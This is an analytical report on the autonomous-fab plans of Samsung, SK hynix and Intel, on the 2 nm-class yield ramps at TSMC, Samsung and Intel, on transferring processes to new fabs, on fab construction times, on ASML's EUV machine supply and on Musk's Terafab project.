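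The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids... "Robots Inspect Equipment* (2026) describes a system in which one program receives an alarm, hands it to a diagnostic agent and starts a response. Samsung's speaker at the same conference said recovery takes about a third as long as before, but didn't say how many faults that covers or whether it has happened outside the simulated fab. Samsung also showed a video of a humanoid robot that takes parts from a delivery robot and inspects a machine. The video was part of a roadmap, so it shows what Samsung hopes to do.

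Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes agents that monitor the company's utilities, such as water, cooling and exhaust. Ultrapure water has to contain less than 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon, because dirtier water can stop lithography. Intel's model now predicts 90 days ahead, instead of 30, when the resin that the water passes through will wear out, and it gives 82 percent fewer false alarms.

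When the software finds something unusual, one agent collects the equipment's history, another suggests causes, and a third checks parts and schedules. The system then drafts a work order, which a person has to approve. Intel says the system has reduced technicians' workload by 15 to 20 percent.

Some of these figures are predictions or are reported inconsistently. Bradley and colleagues estimate that the water model "will deliver" the $7.5 million, so that figure is a prediction of losses avoided. They present the 30 percent as a result of early deployments, but SEMI (2026), on its page for a September 2026 industry webinar, describes Intel as "projecting" it. They claim in their summary that better data tools save more than 120,000 hours of work a year, but in the main text they say up to 120,000. That many hours is about 60 full-time jobs across Intel's sites worldwide.

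The agents also have narrow powers. *From Insight to Action*, by Seeq, which supplies the software that coordinates them, says they can't control equipment directly, change existing work orders or replace an engineer's judgement. Intel's description of the system includes a link through which agents could adjust settings and valves, with human approval for risky actions, so the company may plan to give them more freedom later. None of this concerns the machines that process wafers. Water problems can stop those machines, but detecting water problems faster is little evidence of how well agents would diagnose a new kind of defect.

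SK hynix is trying out AI agents on its packaging and testing lines in Cheongju, South Korea, and expects to finish the trial by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*, which relays a report by the Korean outlet The Elec, says the company judges the agents' reliability as well as the machines' performance. SK hynix has also tied the performance targets of the staff who qualify the equipment to successful validation of the AI software. That may speed up adoption, but it gives the people who judge the agents a reason to pass them. The results would be more convincing if a team without such targets checked them.

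Samsung is asking its suppliers to build AI agents into new machines, according to the same report. It has also built a platform that shares process data with them in real time. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026), relaying the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, presents the platform as groundwork for an unmanned fab. Sharing the data addresses one part of the interoperability problem, since suppliers need to see how their machines behave in use to predict failures.

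Samsung, SK hynix and the American memory maker Micron are in talks to let mobile robots from different suppliers use the same chargers. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, calls it unusual for such rivals to work together on robot parts and interfaces. Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, links the effort to the push for unmanned fabs. The word "alliance" in both headlines overstates the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026) reports discussions among working-level staff, with no approved specification and no schedule. A common charger also wouldn't solve the problems of bagged parts or stuck rings.

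### What the target dates refer to

Chipmakers have announced autonomous fabs for dates between 2027 and 2030, but they use the word for different things.

| Target | What "autonomous" refers to |
|---|---|
| SK hynix, first Yongin fab, 2027 | AI runs every operation without human intervention |
| SK hynix, 2030 | A fab that learns and makes decisions by itself |
| Samsung, 2030 | AI-driven factories across the whole company |
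| Intel, 2029–2030 | "Lights-out" utilities, with human oversight |

The most ambitious target is for SK hynix's first fab in Yongin, which the Dong-A Ilbo reports will open in 2027 as the company's first fully autonomous fab. According to the same article, AI mostly helps optimise processes in SK hynix's existing fabs, and robots move heavy loads and handle toxic substances. Going from that to a fab that runs without human intervention in about a year would be an enormous step.

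Do's date is three years later. He told the conference that because new fabs take a long time to build and ramp up, SK hynix also has to get more out of its existing ones, and that this is why it is moving toward an autonomous fab by 2030. He didn't say where it would be, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026). The two dates are compatible if the Yongin fab opens in 2027 with the necessary systems and automates more decisions in the following years.

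Samsung's 2030 target covers all its factories in South Korea and abroad, including those that make phones and appliances, so a robot that assembles phones could count toward it. The chip division is at an earlier stage. It set up a team for fab robots in September 2026, and the likely first task is maintenance. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the team is still defining routes, work areas and rules for storing parts. By late November the division also had a robotics team under its own vice president, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, an article in South Korea's Electronic Times.

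Respondents to the maintenance survey expected a later date. Their average answer was 8.23 years, which counted from the summer of 2025 means late 2033, and the half who said ten years expected 2035. Some of them work for the companies that have promised autonomous fabs by 2030. The promises and the survey answers can both be right if a fab counts as autonomous while technicians still repair its machines.

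## Case histories of yield ramps

A chipmaker gains most from learning quickly during the yield ramp, when it brings a new process from its first wafers to a profitable yield. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all began making a new generation of chips in volume around the end of 2025, but a year later they were in very different positions. All three processes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel instead of covering only three sides of it.

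### TSMC's 2 nm process

TSMC started volume production of N2, its "2 nm" process, in the fourth quarter of 2025, as planned. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that production began at Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, with a fab near Hsinchu to follow. TSMC usually starts a node with small phone chips, but it started N2 with chips for AI and data centres as well.

TSMC has given no yield percentage for N2. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, promised "good yield" shortly before production began and again described the yield as good on the October 2026 earnings call. At a symposium in April 2025, the company said that N2 had a lower defect density than earlier generations had at the same stage, but gave no absolute values. It has not said what caused the remaining losses.

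TSMC's accounts offer some indirect evidence about N2's yield. N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3 percent to 8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7 to 66.4 percent over the same quarter, which the company blamed mainly on the early N2 ramp. If the larger share of N2 wafers caused the whole decline, N2's margin was around 42 percent, about 26 percentage points below that of TSMC's other work. This estimate is crude because it assumes that N2's margin was constant, and because a low margin can reflect the cost of new machines as well as failed dies. But it suggests that N2 was covering its production costs within a year.

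### Samsung's 2 nm process

Samsung had a head start with gate-all-around transistors, which it put into production at its "3 nm" node in 2022. The first product of its "2 nm" process, SF2, was its own Exynos 2600 phone processor, made in Hwaseong, South Korea. Some Galaxy S26 models carried it in early 2026, so production must have begun by late 2025.

The yield figures for SF2 are leaks. 鲍, in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*, relays a report by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz. The report's unnamed industry sources put the yield at about 30 percent in mid-2025, in the fifties in January 2026, about 55 percent in August and close to 60 percent in late September. UDN's *三星2奈米良率傳逼近60%！喊晶圓代工客戶數2029年前翻四倍 攻AI與HPC* (2026) repeats the ChosunBiz figure, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

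Other estimates from the same weeks disagree. 조 (2026), in *퀄컴-삼성 '2나노' 수주 막판 불발…수율 높였지만 '가격'서 엇갈렸다*, reports that yield rose from under 50 percent at the start of the year to as much as 70 percent. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) attributes an estimate of 60 percent to Bloomberg and a more recent one of 80 percent to technology media.

Samsung hasn't disclosed what caused the losses. In some tests, the Exynos 2600 used more power than Qualcomm's latest chip for the same tasks, and Samsung's engineers have reportedly shifted their focus from yield to power and heat. A chip can pass its production tests, and so count towards the yield, but still be less attractive than a competitor's.

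Qualcomm has confirmed that TSMC will make both of its new 2 nm chips. Reports cited by 조 attribute the failure of Qualcomm's talks with Samsung more to price than to technology. However, Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, is reportedly almost fully booked before it opens, with Tesla as the main customer. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung. TSMC's capacity shortage may explain this interest just as well as Samsung's progress does.

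### Intel's 18A

Intel (2024) announced that the first two products made on 18A, its rival to the 2 nm processes, had booted operating systems less than two quarters after tape-out. Volume production began in the second half of 2025, the year Intel had planned, but the working samples were little evidence of yield. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, later called the yields he found "horrible".

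Intel has since said more about its yield than either competitor:

- In November 2025, Intel vice president John Pitzer said that 18A yields were rising by 7 percent a month, as reported in TrendForce's *Intel’s Two-Front Push* (2025).
- David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, said early in the ramp that yields were high enough to supply the first product but too low for normal profit margins. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind* reports that he expected acceptable costs by the end of 2026 and industry-standard yields in 2027.
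- In November 2026, Tan said that yield had reached about 70 percent. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, covers the statement, which did not specify the kind of yield.

Pitzer's 7 percent could mean percentage points or relative growth. If he meant percentage points, the eight months of improvement he described would have added 56 points and brought yield close to 70 percent by the end of 2025. Tan announced that level a year later, so Pitzer probably meant that each month's yield was 1.07 times the last. At that rate, yield would grow 3.9-fold in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, which would put the "horrible" starting point at about 18 percent. This estimate assumes a constant rate, but the rate may have changed.

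Zinsner partly explained the trouble in June 2026, saying Intel had taken too large a step at once, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). 18A introduced a new transistor and moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, while TSMC left that move for a later process, A16. Intel then decided to stabilise the chips' performance before improving yield month by month.

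*Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covers a July 2026 leak, which claimed that Intel had fixed another problem, variation in yield from one wafer to the next. If the claim is true, the fix probably also made later experiments more informative, since Bohn's simulations showed how easily such variation hides a small improvement.

By October 2026 Intel had cut 18A's costs by 40 percent, according to Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026). A saving that large from yield alone would require yield to rise by two-thirds, for example from 42 to 70 percent. But Intel also credits shorter production times, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026). The manufacturing division still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier.

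Most of that division's work is for Intel itself. Tan announced a first outside customer for 18A in November 2026, but ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) points out that he did so in a remark on stage, without naming the customer or giving the size of the order. Intel's technology chief later said the deal was for 18A-P, a refined version that had entered early low-volume production in June.

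### What a yield percentage leaves out

The published figures look as if they could go into a ranking.

| Process | Date | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | October 2025 and October 2026 | "Good" | Chief executive |
| Samsung SF2 | Mid-2025 | About 30% | Leak |
| Samsung SF2 | January 2026 | Under 50%, or in the fifties | Leak and press estimate |
| Samsung SF2 | September 2026 | Nearly 60%, about 70% or about 80% | Leak and press estimates |
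| Intel 18A | March 2025 | "Horrible" | Chief executive, looking back |
| Intel 18A | November 2026 | About 70% | Chief executive |

None of these figures comes with a die size, and a process with a lower yield can have fewer defects per unit area if its dies are larger. Under the simple Poisson model of yield, a 70 percent yield on a 0.5 cm² die implies 0.71 defects per square centimetre, while a 60 percent yield on a 1 cm² die implies 0.51.

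Die size matters even more when a fab moves from phone chips to AI chips. If the Exynos 2600 measures 1 cm² and 60 percent of its dies work, then at the same defect density less than 2 percent of 8 cm² AI chips would be free of defects, or about 9 percent if the defects cluster moderately. Designers can save many of the defective chips by including spare cores, but then the yield depends on how many faulty cores the customer will accept. 조 (2026), in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다*, expects the next test of Samsung's process to be how many AI chips it can reliably produce.

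The companies may also calculate yield differently. A yield figure can leave out wafers scrapped before the end of the process, or include chips that work only at a lower speed. Intel can sell slower processors as cheaper models, whereas a phone chip sold in one version has to meet a single standard.

### Moving a working process to Arizona

Engineers should have much less to learn when a new fab starts with a process that already works elsewhere. For its first Arizona fab, announced in May 2020, TSMC chose N4, an improved version of a process it had run in Taiwan since 2020. The fab ran its first engineering wafers in April 2024 and began volume production in the last quarter of that year.

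For its Arizona fab, TSMC copied the process recipes, the types of machine and the measurements engineers use to check each step. But it had to learn again how to build a fab under American rules, find local suppliers and train a workforce. In July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, though production started slightly ahead of the revised date. It sent hundreds of newly hired engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more, and brought experienced employees from Taiwan to get the machines running.

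In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, reportedly told a webinar that yield in Arizona was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Wei said in January 2025 that the two were comparable. Both statements come from the company, and Cassidy's concerned early production, when a fab has new machines and experts watching a small number of wafers. Even if the yields were only equal, Arizona had matched an established fab within about nine months of its first wafers, while Intel took about 20 months to raise 18A's yield from "horrible" to 70 percent.

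This suggests that most of what is learned during a ramp is about the process and can be transferred to a new site, provided that people move too. Construction, machine installation and hiring took most of the four and a half years in Arizona, so yield was not the main delay. The new location also costs money after the yield has caught up. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) lists overseas fabs among the burdens on TSMC's margin.

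TSMC has finished building a second Arizona fab and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, a little earlier than planned. It is also discussing the use of Terafab, Elon Musk's fab project, but Wei said on the October call that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab. He may want to protect trade secrets, or may doubt that anyone else could run the process well from written instructions.

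Samsung is attempting a harder transfer in Taylor. CNews reports that trial production was due in autumn 2026 and volume production in 2027, with a capacity of up to 50,000 wafers a month. Engineers there will have to determine whether failures come from the new site or from a process that is still improving in South Korea. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argues that yield and stable output at Taylor will decide whether Samsung can turn its large orders into a wider recovery.

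### Copy Exactly!

Intel had trouble moving processes into factories long before 18A. In the 1980s, its development engineers handed a process to a factory, whose own engineers then chose some of the machines and made improvements. Yields often fell after the move, and finding the cause took a long time because so much had changed at once. Intel responded with a method called Copy Exactly!, under which it copied everything that might affect the process, down to the finest detail, unless copying was impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage.

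Engineers check the copy at four levels:

1. They compare what goes into the machines, such as the purity of the gases and water.
2. They compare the machines' own readings, such as pressure and temperature.
3. They compare measurements of the wafers during production, such as film thickness.
4. They compare the electrical tests and yields of finished wafers.

Suppose the new fab has a longer pipe between a pump and a deposition chamber, so the pressure takes half a second longer to settle and the film comes out slightly too thick. An engineer who only compared final yields might spend months looking for the cause. Under Copy Exactly!, engineers would see the slower pressure change at the second check, before the fab had finished its first wafer.

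Copying is useful because it preserves helpful details that engineers can't explain or haven't noticed. Leachman's chipmakers, for instance, couldn't say why keeping a wafer on one lithography machine raised yield.

Copy Exactly! slows local improvement. If an engineer in one fab finds a better setting, the other fabs have to agree to it and adopt it too, so that all the fabs stay the same. An AI system that proposes recipe changes would face the same restriction, although each approved change would improve several fabs. Copy Exactly! also helps little with the first ramp of a process, when there is no good original to copy. The two sites that make 18A, in Arizona and Oregon, could have matched perfectly and still had the same poor yield.

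### Knowledge that nobody has written down

TSMC's training programme and Intel's copying both make up for gaps in the documents. A recipe might specify 50 seconds of etching at a certain pressure, but not which small change in a sensor reading means a seal is about to fail, or which alarm the night-shift engineers have learned to ignore.

Process engineers hold much of this knowledge, because they remember which explanations they have tried and rejected. Fabs usually record the change that solved a problem more carefully than the ones that didn't. Specialists in the analysis laboratories know what different failures look like under the microscope. According to *삼성·SK, 반도체 수율 확보 총력…'분석실' 대거 업그레이드* (권, 2026), these laboratories find out why a fault occurred and advise the departments responsible for the process, machines, design and materials. Samsung has one for each business unit and production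 line, and is buying equipment that can examine whole wafers as well as single dies.

The machine makers' field staff hold another part of this knowledge. They service the same type of machine for many customers, so they may have seen a fault that is new to the fab. Confidentiality rules limit what they can pass on, but they can still recognise a worn valve by its symptoms. Saleem reports in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* that about 60 partners, mostly machine makers, have joined Samsung's data-sharing platform. Vendors used to have to send technicians to inspect some machines. They can now diagnose those machines remotely from live data, though the diagnosis still depends on an expert's judgement.

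SK Group is trying to capture veterans' judgement by recording their decisions. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that the system collects data their work already produces, so veterans don't have to write anything down. SK plans to build the resulting know-how into AI agents that anyone can use. SK hynix has a separate assistant for new development engineers, based on old technical documents, recipes, troubleshooting guides and the experience of senior colleagues.

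Recording decisions should work well for judgements that people make often and from data the system also has. If experienced staff ignore a certain pressure alarm whenever it follows a chamber cleaning, a few dozen cases would reveal the pattern. Recording will work less well when the reason for a decision never enters the log, as in the earlier example of the gas line that a contractor had reconnected.

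The log also doesn't record what would have happened if the veterans had chosen differently. Suppose they respond to 200 similar alarms by stopping the machine 60 times and watching it 140 times, and five of the watched machines go on to spoil wafers. The records show that watching was safe in 135 cases, but not how many of the 60 stops were necessary. An AI trained on these records could imitate the veterans perfectly, including any habit of stopping too often. To learn how many stops were necessary, the fab would have to let some suspect machines run and risk losing wafers.

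A veteran's decisions on an old node may be misleading on a new one with different transistors, and the fab has the fewest relevant decisions to learn from during the ramp. SK's project is still being validated at affiliates in other industries, so there is no evidence yet on how much of a fab engineer's knowledge it would capture.

### What the ramps show about AI

All three chipmakers use machine learning in their fabs. The difference between their ramps could mean that TSMC uses it better, but there are several other explanations.

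| | TSMC N2 | Samsung SF2 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical step | New type of transistor | Type of transistor in production since 2022 | New type of transistor and power wiring on the back |
| First products | Phone and data-centre chips | Samsung's own phone chip | Intel's own PC processors |
| Contract business | 72.5% of the market | 5.9% of the market | Mostly internal work |

The size of the technological step could explain Intel's trouble, and is consistent with Zinsner's account of it. It doesn't explain Samsung's trouble, because Samsung already had three years of experience with its type of transistor. Differences in production volume and the variety of designs could explain both. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Le 2 nm de TSMC démarre sur les chapeaux de roues* (2026) reports that, according to TSMC's Kevin Zhang, N2 has had four times as many tape-outs as N3. More designs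 expose more of a process's weaknesses, though a process that already works well also attracts more designs. Money probably matters too. TSMC can pay for experiments from its profits, whereas Intel's manufacturing division loses money. Wang's *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (2026) reports that Samsung's contract business had a long period of underused capacity.

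AI may also be part of these explanations. A company that runs more wafers collects more data, so its models may improve because its business is larger. Three companies are too few to separate these causes, and none of them has published how much it used AI during the ramp.

AI has not made recent yield ramps obviously faster than those of 25 years ago. In Leachman's survey, yield losses at the "180 nm" node fell by an average of 6.5 percent a month. Samsung's fell by 3.7 percent a month between mid-2025 and September 2026 if its yield rose from 30 to 60 percent, but by 8 percent if it reached 80. Intel's fell by about 5 percent a month if 18A's yield really started at 18 percent. AI may still have helped, because the new processes are far more complicated and might have taken longer to ramp without it.

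Intel's next process, 14A, shows the same difficulty within one company. Zinsner says 14A's defect density is falling faster than expected, at a rate Intel has not seen since its "22 nm" node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Better AI tools could be responsible, but Intel's engineers had also learned how to make the new transistor and back-side power wiring on the preceding process, 18A.

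A chipmaker could learn more by introducing an AI system at one of two fabs that run the same process, then at the other six months later. Intel makes 18A at two sites and could try this, but it would have to suspend Copy Exactly!, its method for preventing such differences between fabs, for those six months.

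## How fast fabs and lithography machines can be added

Once a fab runs at a good yield, its owner can make many more chips only by adding machines or building another fab. TSMC's first Arizona fab produced its first wafer nearly four years after the company announced the project.

### From decision to volume production

A new fab goes through six stages:

1. The company chooses a site and applies for permits.
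2. Builders lay the foundations and put up the shell.
3. They fit out the cleanroom, where filters keep dust out of the air, and the systems that supply it with power, water and gases.
4. Technicians install, connect and qualify the machines.
5. Engineers run the first wafers to find out whether the machines can make working chips together.
6. The fab adds machines and wafers until it reaches volume production.

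The best measurements of how long fabs take to build run from the start of construction to production. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The world average was 682 days. *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, from Tom's Hardware, compares this with the averages for individual countries and regions.

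| Location | Average days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

American fabs took about 675 days to build in the 1990s and 2000s, but 918 in the 2010s. Fabs built in the 2010s took 642 days in Taiwan and 675 in China. These averages mix small, simple fabs with huge, advanced ones, so the differences may partly reflect what each country was building. But Tom's Hardware's more recent *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* also finds that an American fab takes twice as long to build as one in Taiwan.

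VerWey's study attributes much of the delay to American regulation. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 government report that put permitting at 12 to 18 months for larger fabs. Full federal environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018, though not every fab needs one. But a company needs some of these permits before it can start building, and VerWey counts days only from the start of construction. Permits may therefore explain less of the gap in the table than the study's title suggests, and the gap in total time from decision to production may be larger than the table shows.

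Building a large fab takes a lot of labor in any country. TechSpot reports an industry estimate of 30 to 40 million working hours, or 15,000 to 20,000 people working for a year. The cleanroom holds about 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each. The fab costs more than $20 billion in total, of which $4–6 billion is spent on the building and most of the rest on machines.

Many stages can overlap. A company can order machines while it waits for permits, and train staff at an existing fab while builders work on the new one, as TSMC did with its Arizona recruits. Technicians can install machines in a finished part of the cleanroom while builders complete the rest. TSMC plans to begin installing machines in its second Japanese fab and start mass production there, both in 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026). Other stages must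 happen in order. Technicians can't install sensitive machines in a dusty, unfinished building, and a fab can't finish a wafer until it has at least one working machine for every type of step.

Companies also slow projects down on purpose. TrendForce attributed an early delay at Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, to missing subsidies and gave 2025 as the new date. Samsung missed that date too. A chipmaker without subsidies or customers has little reason to hurry, because an idle fab loses money.

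### Why EUV machines are slow to multiply

An advanced fab can buy most types of machine from more than one company, but extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines come only from ASML. Inside each one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine needs a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Tiny errors in the mirrors' shape would blur the pattern printed on the wafer.

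The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of these mirrors. According to a longform.social commentary on ASML's annual report, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly to pay for more production capacity. The commentary also says ASML considers it uneconomic to have several suppliers for such complex parts. A new supplier would have to learn to make the mirrors and then prove that they work in a finished machine. ASML has 5,100 suppliers in total, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and a shortage at any of them can delay a machine if nobody else makes the part.

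ASML then has to assemble and test the machine, ship about 180 tonnes of equipment to the customer, reassemble it and show that it prints accurately. Industry estimates are four to five months for assembly and seven to nine months in total, including installation.

Even so, output is growing quickly. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the next table are from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the later ones are from ASML's July results (2026). ASML calls its standard machines low-NA. High-NA machines are newer and more expensive, and they print finer patterns.

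| Year | Low-NA machines | High-NA machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sales |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sales |
| 2026 | About 65 | – | Capacity |
| 2027 | About 85 | – | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | About 105 to 110 | – | Increase under study |

The range for 2028 depends on whether ASML's 30 percent increase would be measured from its 2026 or its 2027 capacity. Some commentators say ASML makes 65 EUV machines a quarter, which is about four times too high. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The commentators may be confusing EUV machines with lithography machines of all kinds, of which ASML sold 67 new ones in the first quarter of 2026.

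If ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028, it will have increased its yearly output two and a half times in three years. That would be fast growth for such a complicated product, and it comes mostly from customers' willingness to order. ASML told investors in July that its existing cleanrooms were enough for the planned increases and that it would work with its suppliers if demand rose further (Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). Its own floor space is not the main limit for now, but it expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

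ASML can also add capacity by upgrading machines its customers already have. In 2025 it upgraded many of them to process more wafers, and these upgrades don't appear in the count of machines sold.

ASML's results imply an average price of about €240 million per EUV machine. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV sales of €11.6 billion for 2025, or €242 million for each of the 48 machines. The 17 machines sold in the third quarter of 2026 brought in €4.1 billion, or €241 million each. Heise's *Lithography systems* estimates €170–200 million for a standard machine and about €350 million for a High-NA one. If the four High-NA machines of 2025 cost that much, the standard ones averaged €232 million, so Heise's estimate for a standard machine looks out of date.

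### How many machines a fab needs

A wafer passes through an EUV machine once for every layer that needs EUV light. The number of machines is therefore

N = (W × L) / P

where W is the number of wafers the fab starts each month, L the number of EUV layers, and P the number of passes that one machine completes in a month.

TSMC plans to process 15,000 wafers a month at "3 nm" in its second Japanese fab. Shilov's *Rapidus to reportedly install 10 EUV chipmaking tools at its fab* gives 20 to 25 EUV layers for this node. At 25 layers per wafer, the fab needs 375,000 EUV passes a month. ASML's NXE:3800E processes up to 220 wafers an hour, or about 160,000 a month if it runs without a break, so in theory 2.3 machines would be enough.

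Machines stop for service, and some layers need a longer exposure than the one used to reach 220 wafers an hour. Shilov estimates that five machines could support 17,000 to 20,000 wafers a month at Rapidus, assuming 20 EUV layers. That implies 68,000 to 80,000 passes per machine each month, less than half the theoretical maximum. At this rate, TSMC's fab needs about five machines, which would cost €1.2 billion at the average price and use almost 8 percent of ASML's capacity for 2026.

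The table repeats the calculation for larger fabs, with 20 to 25 layers and the same range of passes. The middle row uses Tom's Hardware's estimate of TSMC's "2 nm" capacity at the end of 2026. The bottom row uses the long-term target of Elon Musk's Terafab project, which is 300,000 logic wafers a month (wafers that carry processors rather than memory chips).

| Wafers a month | EUV machines | Share of ASML's 2026 capacity |
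|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 9% |
| 90,000 | 23 to 34 | 35 to 52% |
| 300,000 | 75 to 111 | 115 to 171% |

These estimates are rough because Shilov's figure for Rapidus is rough and newer processes may use more EUV layers. By the same arithmetic, if every machine from 2026 went to logic fabs, the whole industry could add capacity for at most about 180,000 to 260,000 wafers a month. The real increase will be much smaller, since memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter.

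### Terafab

Terafab, a joint venture of Tesla and SpaceX, is trying to build a fab much faster than usual. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, announced it in March 2026. It plans to make enough chips each year to draw a total of one terawatt of power. The research firm Gartner puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at roughly 44 gigawatts in late 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, 2026).

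The project has moved quickly so far. In April 2026 SpaceX began building a research facility in Austin, Texas, and in May it applied to Grimes County, northwest of Houston, to build the main site (Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*, 2026). The application listed an investment of $55 billion, which could rise to $119 billion. The first phase, worth $16.8 billion, was the largest non-residential construction project to start in the United States in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* describes photographs from late November of new buildings going up.

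Musk hopes for a working test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production at the main site in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. The test chip will contain only static memory (SRAM), a circuit with a repeating layout that chipmakers commonly use to refine a new process. On SpaceX's earnings call in October, Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and said he put "big error bars" on them. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried Reuters' report of the call, adds that Musk's companies have often missed his schedules.

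A project begun in mid-October 2026 would reach production in late August 2028 if construction took the world average time in VerWey's study, or in April 2029 if it took the American average for the 2010s. As far as construction goes, Musk's target is therefore less extreme than it sounds. But VerWey measured the time to production, not to high volume, and most of the fabs in the study were smaller and simpler. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, an advanced fab usually takes three years or more from planning to volume production, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has made chips before. Terafab would also need time to raise its yield after the first wafers.

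The more unusual part of the plan is to put mask making, wafer processing, packaging and testing on one site. According to IT之家's *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星*, the Austin facility is to make and test about ten chips a year. Engineers could test a chip, make new masks and run the next version without sending anything to another company. Press reports say Terafab's goal is to cut a design cycle of six to nine months to a few weeks.

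Suppose one cycle takes two weeks for masks, 12 weeks in the fab, and four weeks for packaging and testing. If having everything on one site cut the masks to one week and the packaging and testing to one week, the cycle would fall from 18 weeks to 14. Running the experiments as hot lots, which get priority and take about half as long in the fab, would cut it to about eight weeks. That priority is easier to arrange in a research facility than in a fab with orders to fill. A cycle of three or four weeks looks possible for changes to the upper wiring of half-finished wafers kept in stock, but not for a new transistor.

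Intel joined the project in April to provide a manufacturing process, which is what Terafab lacks most. The companies haven't explained how the partnership will work. According to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*, relaying a December report by the technology site The Information, Terafab has begun to receive information about Intel's 14A process, and Intel employees are helping to choose machines. If Terafab is late, Intel may make Tesla's chips in its own fabs. But 14A is still in development, so Terafab would have no finished process to copy. Terafab has named no partner for memory, which is to take up 70 percent of its wafers.

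Machine supply is the most serious doubt about Terafab. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. The Information reported that Terafab told ASML in the summer it might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, and that ASML's forecasts included little of this demand because insiders thought the project too ambitious. If ASML makes 85 machines in 2027 and between 85 and 110 in each of the next three years, 100 machines would be about a quarter to 30 percent of its output over the four years.

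The reported value of that order, $40 billion, is based on a price of $400 million per machine, but ASML's average price in the third quarter was about $270 million. Heise's estimate for High-NA machines is close to $400 million. Either Terafab wants mainly High-NA machines, of which ASML sold four in 2025, or the reports used the wrong price and the order would cost about $27 billion.

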